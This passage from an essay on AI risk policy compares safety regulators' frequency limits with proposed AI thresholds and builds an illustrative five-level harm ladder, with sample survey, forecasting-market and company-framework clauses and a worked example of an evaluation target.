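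These scales sort events by size but set no limit on how often they may happen. Safety regulators do set such limits, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several of them.

| Field | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
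| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

Regulators derived the aviation figure by dividing up a larger one. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible system failures that could cause such an accident, so they limited each to one per billion flight-hours.

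British nuclear regulators use two risk limits. When a risk falls between them, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Limits on large accidents often take the form of a line on an F/N diagram, which plots the frequency *F* of accidents that kill at least *N* people. The line slopes downwards, so larger accidents must be rarer. A simple version is:

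*F*(*N*) ≤ *F*(1,000) × (1,000 / *N*)^*a*

If *a* is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be at least ten times rarer. If *a* is 2, it must be at least a hundred times rarer, which reflects a stronger aversion to large disasters.

Such a line can be extended to AI. If it starts from Britain's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 deaths, with *a* at 1, the limit for killing a tenth of humanity is about 1 in 8 billion per year. The lowest median that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave in 2026 for an AI catastrophe of that size was 0.08% by 2030, or about 1 in 6,000 per year. That is more than a million times the limit. Either a rule for transporting chemicals by lorry is the wrong one for AI, or experts think AI is imposing a risk that no regulator would accept from another industry. Using common units shows how large the gap is, but not which explanation is right.

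The British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. We can calculate that difference because both countries express their limits in deaths and yearly frequency. A realistic aim for AI would be thresholds that can be compared in the same way, even if they differ.

### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to set limits of this kind, such as a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A company would choose the limit, then use risk models to find the level of ability at which an AI model would exceed it. That level would become the capability threshold, which the company would mainly rely on for day-to-day decisions.

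This indirect route exists because risk estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know about their models, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in society. Koessler and colleagues therefore think risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. Even so, a risk threshold lets a company compare biological and cyber risks in the same units, so that it doesn't spend heavily on one while neglecting the other.

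They add that limits on added risk should be in absolute terms, not ratios, and that a limit must be stricter if it covers fewer kinds of accident. American regulators once set a separate limit of 0.00003 expected casualties per rocket launch for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 0.0001, which is about the sum of the three. Someone who compared 0.00003 with 0.0001 without knowing this would think the rules had become about three times as loose.

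*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, suggests graded scales that start with bands such as 0–10 and 11–100 deaths and could extend to 10 million. But it recommends no standard scale, and the thresholds it proposes mostly describe what a model can do. For example, a model crosses the threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet and technical manuals.

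The paper's best test for a threshold is whether several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Its own wording might fail that test, since it defines "substantial" only as greater than detectable. The paper also recommends a margin of safety, such as requiring the upper end of a confidence interval, not just the average, to stay below the threshold. It calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds because waiting for reliable data could mean waiting until after the harm.

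The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes thresholds for dangerous abilities from thresholds for acceptable deployment, which apply once safeguards are in place. It would like developers to harmonise the baselines for their deployment thresholds. One approach it mentions is for each developer to match the ecosystem's current safety standards and share enough information for others to do the same. This could prevent a race to the bottom, but if standards were poor across the industry, every developer could still meet them.

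Official standards have not filled the gap. In February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues noted that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models, and they listed tying risk acceptance criteria to actual harms as an open problem. The UK's 2026 register has a working severity scale, but it covers national emergencies in general. The EU's code leaves each company to set its own tiers.

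There is more agreement about who should set the limits. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set them, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. Kasirzadeh suggests international working groups that would have to justify each number and say how often to review it.

### A five-level ladder

In the illustrative ladder below, levels two to four each start at 100 times the death toll of the level before. The money column assumes $10 million per death, a little below the values US agencies use. The column stops at $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, because larger losses have no clear meaning.

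| Level | Deaths | Economic damage | Death thresholds at this level | Money thresholds at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 999 | $100 million to $10 billion | SB 53: more than 50, including serious injuries | SB 53: more than $1 billion |
| 2 | 1,000 to 99,999 | $10 billion to $1 trillion | OpenAI's severe harm: thousands, including grave injuries | OpenAI: hundreds of billions; Saeri and colleagues: $100 billion |
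| 3 | 100,000 to 9,999,999 | $1 trillion to $100 trillion | Saeri and colleagues: more than 1 million | Bostrom and Cirkovic's upper point: $10 trillion |
| 4 | 10 million to a tenth of humanity | No figure | Bostrom and Cirkovic's upper point: 10 million | None |
| 5 | More than a tenth of humanity | No figure | The 2022 tournament | None |

A definition needs separate levels for deaths and money because the two can differ. The survey by Saeri and colleagues is at Level 3 for deaths but only Level 2 for money, so readers can see that its "catastrophe" might be an expensive event with few victims. The two levels match in SB 53, as they do in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Britain's threshold for a catastrophic emergency is almost exactly where Level 2 begins.

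Levels can't replace exact numbers. An accident that kills 20 people is at Level 1 but below SB 53's threshold, so the law would still need its figure of 50. Levels can be used to check one estimate against another. By the nesting test, the chance of more than a million deaths must lie between the chance of reaching Level 4 and the chance of reaching Level 3.

### One level, four documents

Suppose that a survey, a prediction market, a company and an evaluator all want to address Level 2. They could start from the same definition:

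> An incident reaches Level 2 if, within a year of its start, it kills at least 1,000 people who would probably have survived if no AI system had been involved. Deaths from separate uses of a system count toward separate incidents, even if the same fault caused them all.

The words "had no AI system been involved" set both the causal standard and the baseline. The causal standard is a version of the legal "but-for" test, which Koessler and colleagues treat as the minimum for causation. Because the baseline rules out every AI system, a company can't exclude deaths on the grounds that a rival's model would have given the same help. Of the four invented events from the first section, only the pathogen would count, provided that the group couldn't have made it without AI. The blackout, with 300 deaths and $40 billion in damage, would reach Level 2 only under a matching definition based on financial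 damage.

The survey item can be short:

> What is the probability that at least one incident reaching Level 2 will begin between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031? You may answer with a percentage or with odds, such as 1 in 5,000.

Respondents should see the same question for all five levels on one page. Questions about money should be in a separate set, to avoid the ambiguity in Saeri and colleagues' survey.

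A market question needs the same event and dates, plus rules for settling it:

> Will an incident reaching Level 2 begin between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031? The question resolves "yes" if an official inquiry finds by the end of 2034 that one did. If no inquiry has reported by then, three judges named in advance will decide by majority, using the World Health Organization's estimate of deaths or, if there is none, the national government's.

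The market's probability should be slightly lower than the survey's, because some incidents will happen without anyone proving AI's part in them.

The framework clause adds a risk acceptance criterion, here borrowed from the British rules on dangerous substances:

> We will not release a model or use it internally if the chance that it will contribute to an incident reaching Level 2 in the next 12 months is above 1 in 10,000. If the chance is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, we will reduce it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. We will publish our estimate as a range and apply these limits to its upper end.

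By contrast, an auditor could not use Google's rule for automated research to fail a model, at least in the version of the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed. That rule allows deployment if, for example, safeguards have brought the risk to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk", which depends partly on whether they have reduced it to "an acceptable level".

The clause limits the risk from each model separately. If ten companies each had a model at the limit, the combined chance could be about 1 in 1,000 per year. A regulator who wanted a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the whole industry would have to divide it among the companies, as the aviation regulators divided theirs among failures.

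An evaluation target can then follow from the clause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five groups a year try to make a dangerous virus, and that 2% of those who succeed go on to kill at least 1,000 people. Evaluators give 100 novices access to the model and ask them to make a harmless stand-in for the virus, and all of them fail. That is reassuring, but with 100 people the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. The yearly chance of an incident could therefore be:

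5 × 3% × 2% = 0.3%

This is 30 times the company's limit of 0.01%. To meet the limit through the trial alone, evaluators would need about 3,000 novices, all of whom failed. A more practical target also tests the safeguards:

> None of 100 novices with unrestricted access to the model makes the stand-in virus, and the model's safeguards stop at least 97% of realistic attempts to get such help.

Together, these results would lower the upper estimate to about 0.009%. The inputs are very uncertain, and the target covers only one path to Level 2, so the company would have to divide its limit among this path and all the others. But the company can now work out how a change in the harm threshold would change the test. Suppose the clause covered Level 3, with a limit 100 times stricter, and 0.1% of successful groups would kill at least 100,000 people. The safeguards would then have to stop more than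 99% of attempts.

### A separate field for irreversibility

A bloodless but permanent dictatorship would not appear anywhere on this ladder. A separate field could record it without anyone having to decide how many deaths it is equivalent to. The field could have four values:

- **A:** people can probably recover within ten years.
- **B:** recovery is possible but would probably take longer.
- **C:** nobody knows a way to recover.
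- **Unknown:** the evidence doesn't support any of these.

The field should also record what people have lost and how many are affected. Otherwise, a leaked model would look as bad as a dictatorship, because nobody can retrieve the copies. An entry for the leak might read "C, control of one model, no one yet harmed", and one for the dictatorship might read "C, free elections, 300 million people".

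A company could promise to treat any C that affects more than 100 million people as seriously as Level 4, whatever the death toll. A forecasting question would need to replace permanence with something a judge could observe, such as whether the same party still held power after ten years without a free election. A legislature would probably do best to use this field for planning and disclosure, not for penalties.

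### Objections to a shared scale

A level is less precise than most of the thresholds it would accompany. For example, two analysts who expected 3,000 and 30,000 deaths would both choose Level 2. A ladder could still give a false impression of precision, since nobody can predict whether an attack would kill 999 people or 1,000. The probability estimates are less reliable than the levels, but if a company's range of estimates crosses the limit, the company needs more evidence or stronger safeguards.

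Developers might also lower their estimates to stay just below a limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, such as obtaining a weapon and releasing it, so that no single person can control the total. A middle zone like the one in the British rules also helps, because a company that reports 1 in 11,000 still has to keep reducing the risk, which it wouldn't have to do under a single limit.

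A statute can still have the single clear trigger that lawyers may want, because a legislature can choose a number and note its level on the ladder beside it. The number should stay in the statute, because otherwise whoever maintains the ladder could change the law by revising a boundary. Laws can also attach different duties to different amounts of harm, as SB 53 does.

The best objection is that thresholds should differ because their purposes do. This is right, and it is a strong argument against a single shared number, but a much weaker one against a ladder, which lets California stay at Level 1 and the tournament at Level 5. Any worldwide scale still has a limit because, as Raman and colleagues point out, damage that a rich country could absorb may be catastrophic elsewhere. A loss of $1 billion is less than 0.1% of California's annual output but more than a third of the Gambia's. A country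 like the Gambia would have good reason to write a lower money threshold into its own law, or to set one as a share of national income and publish the dollar equivalent.
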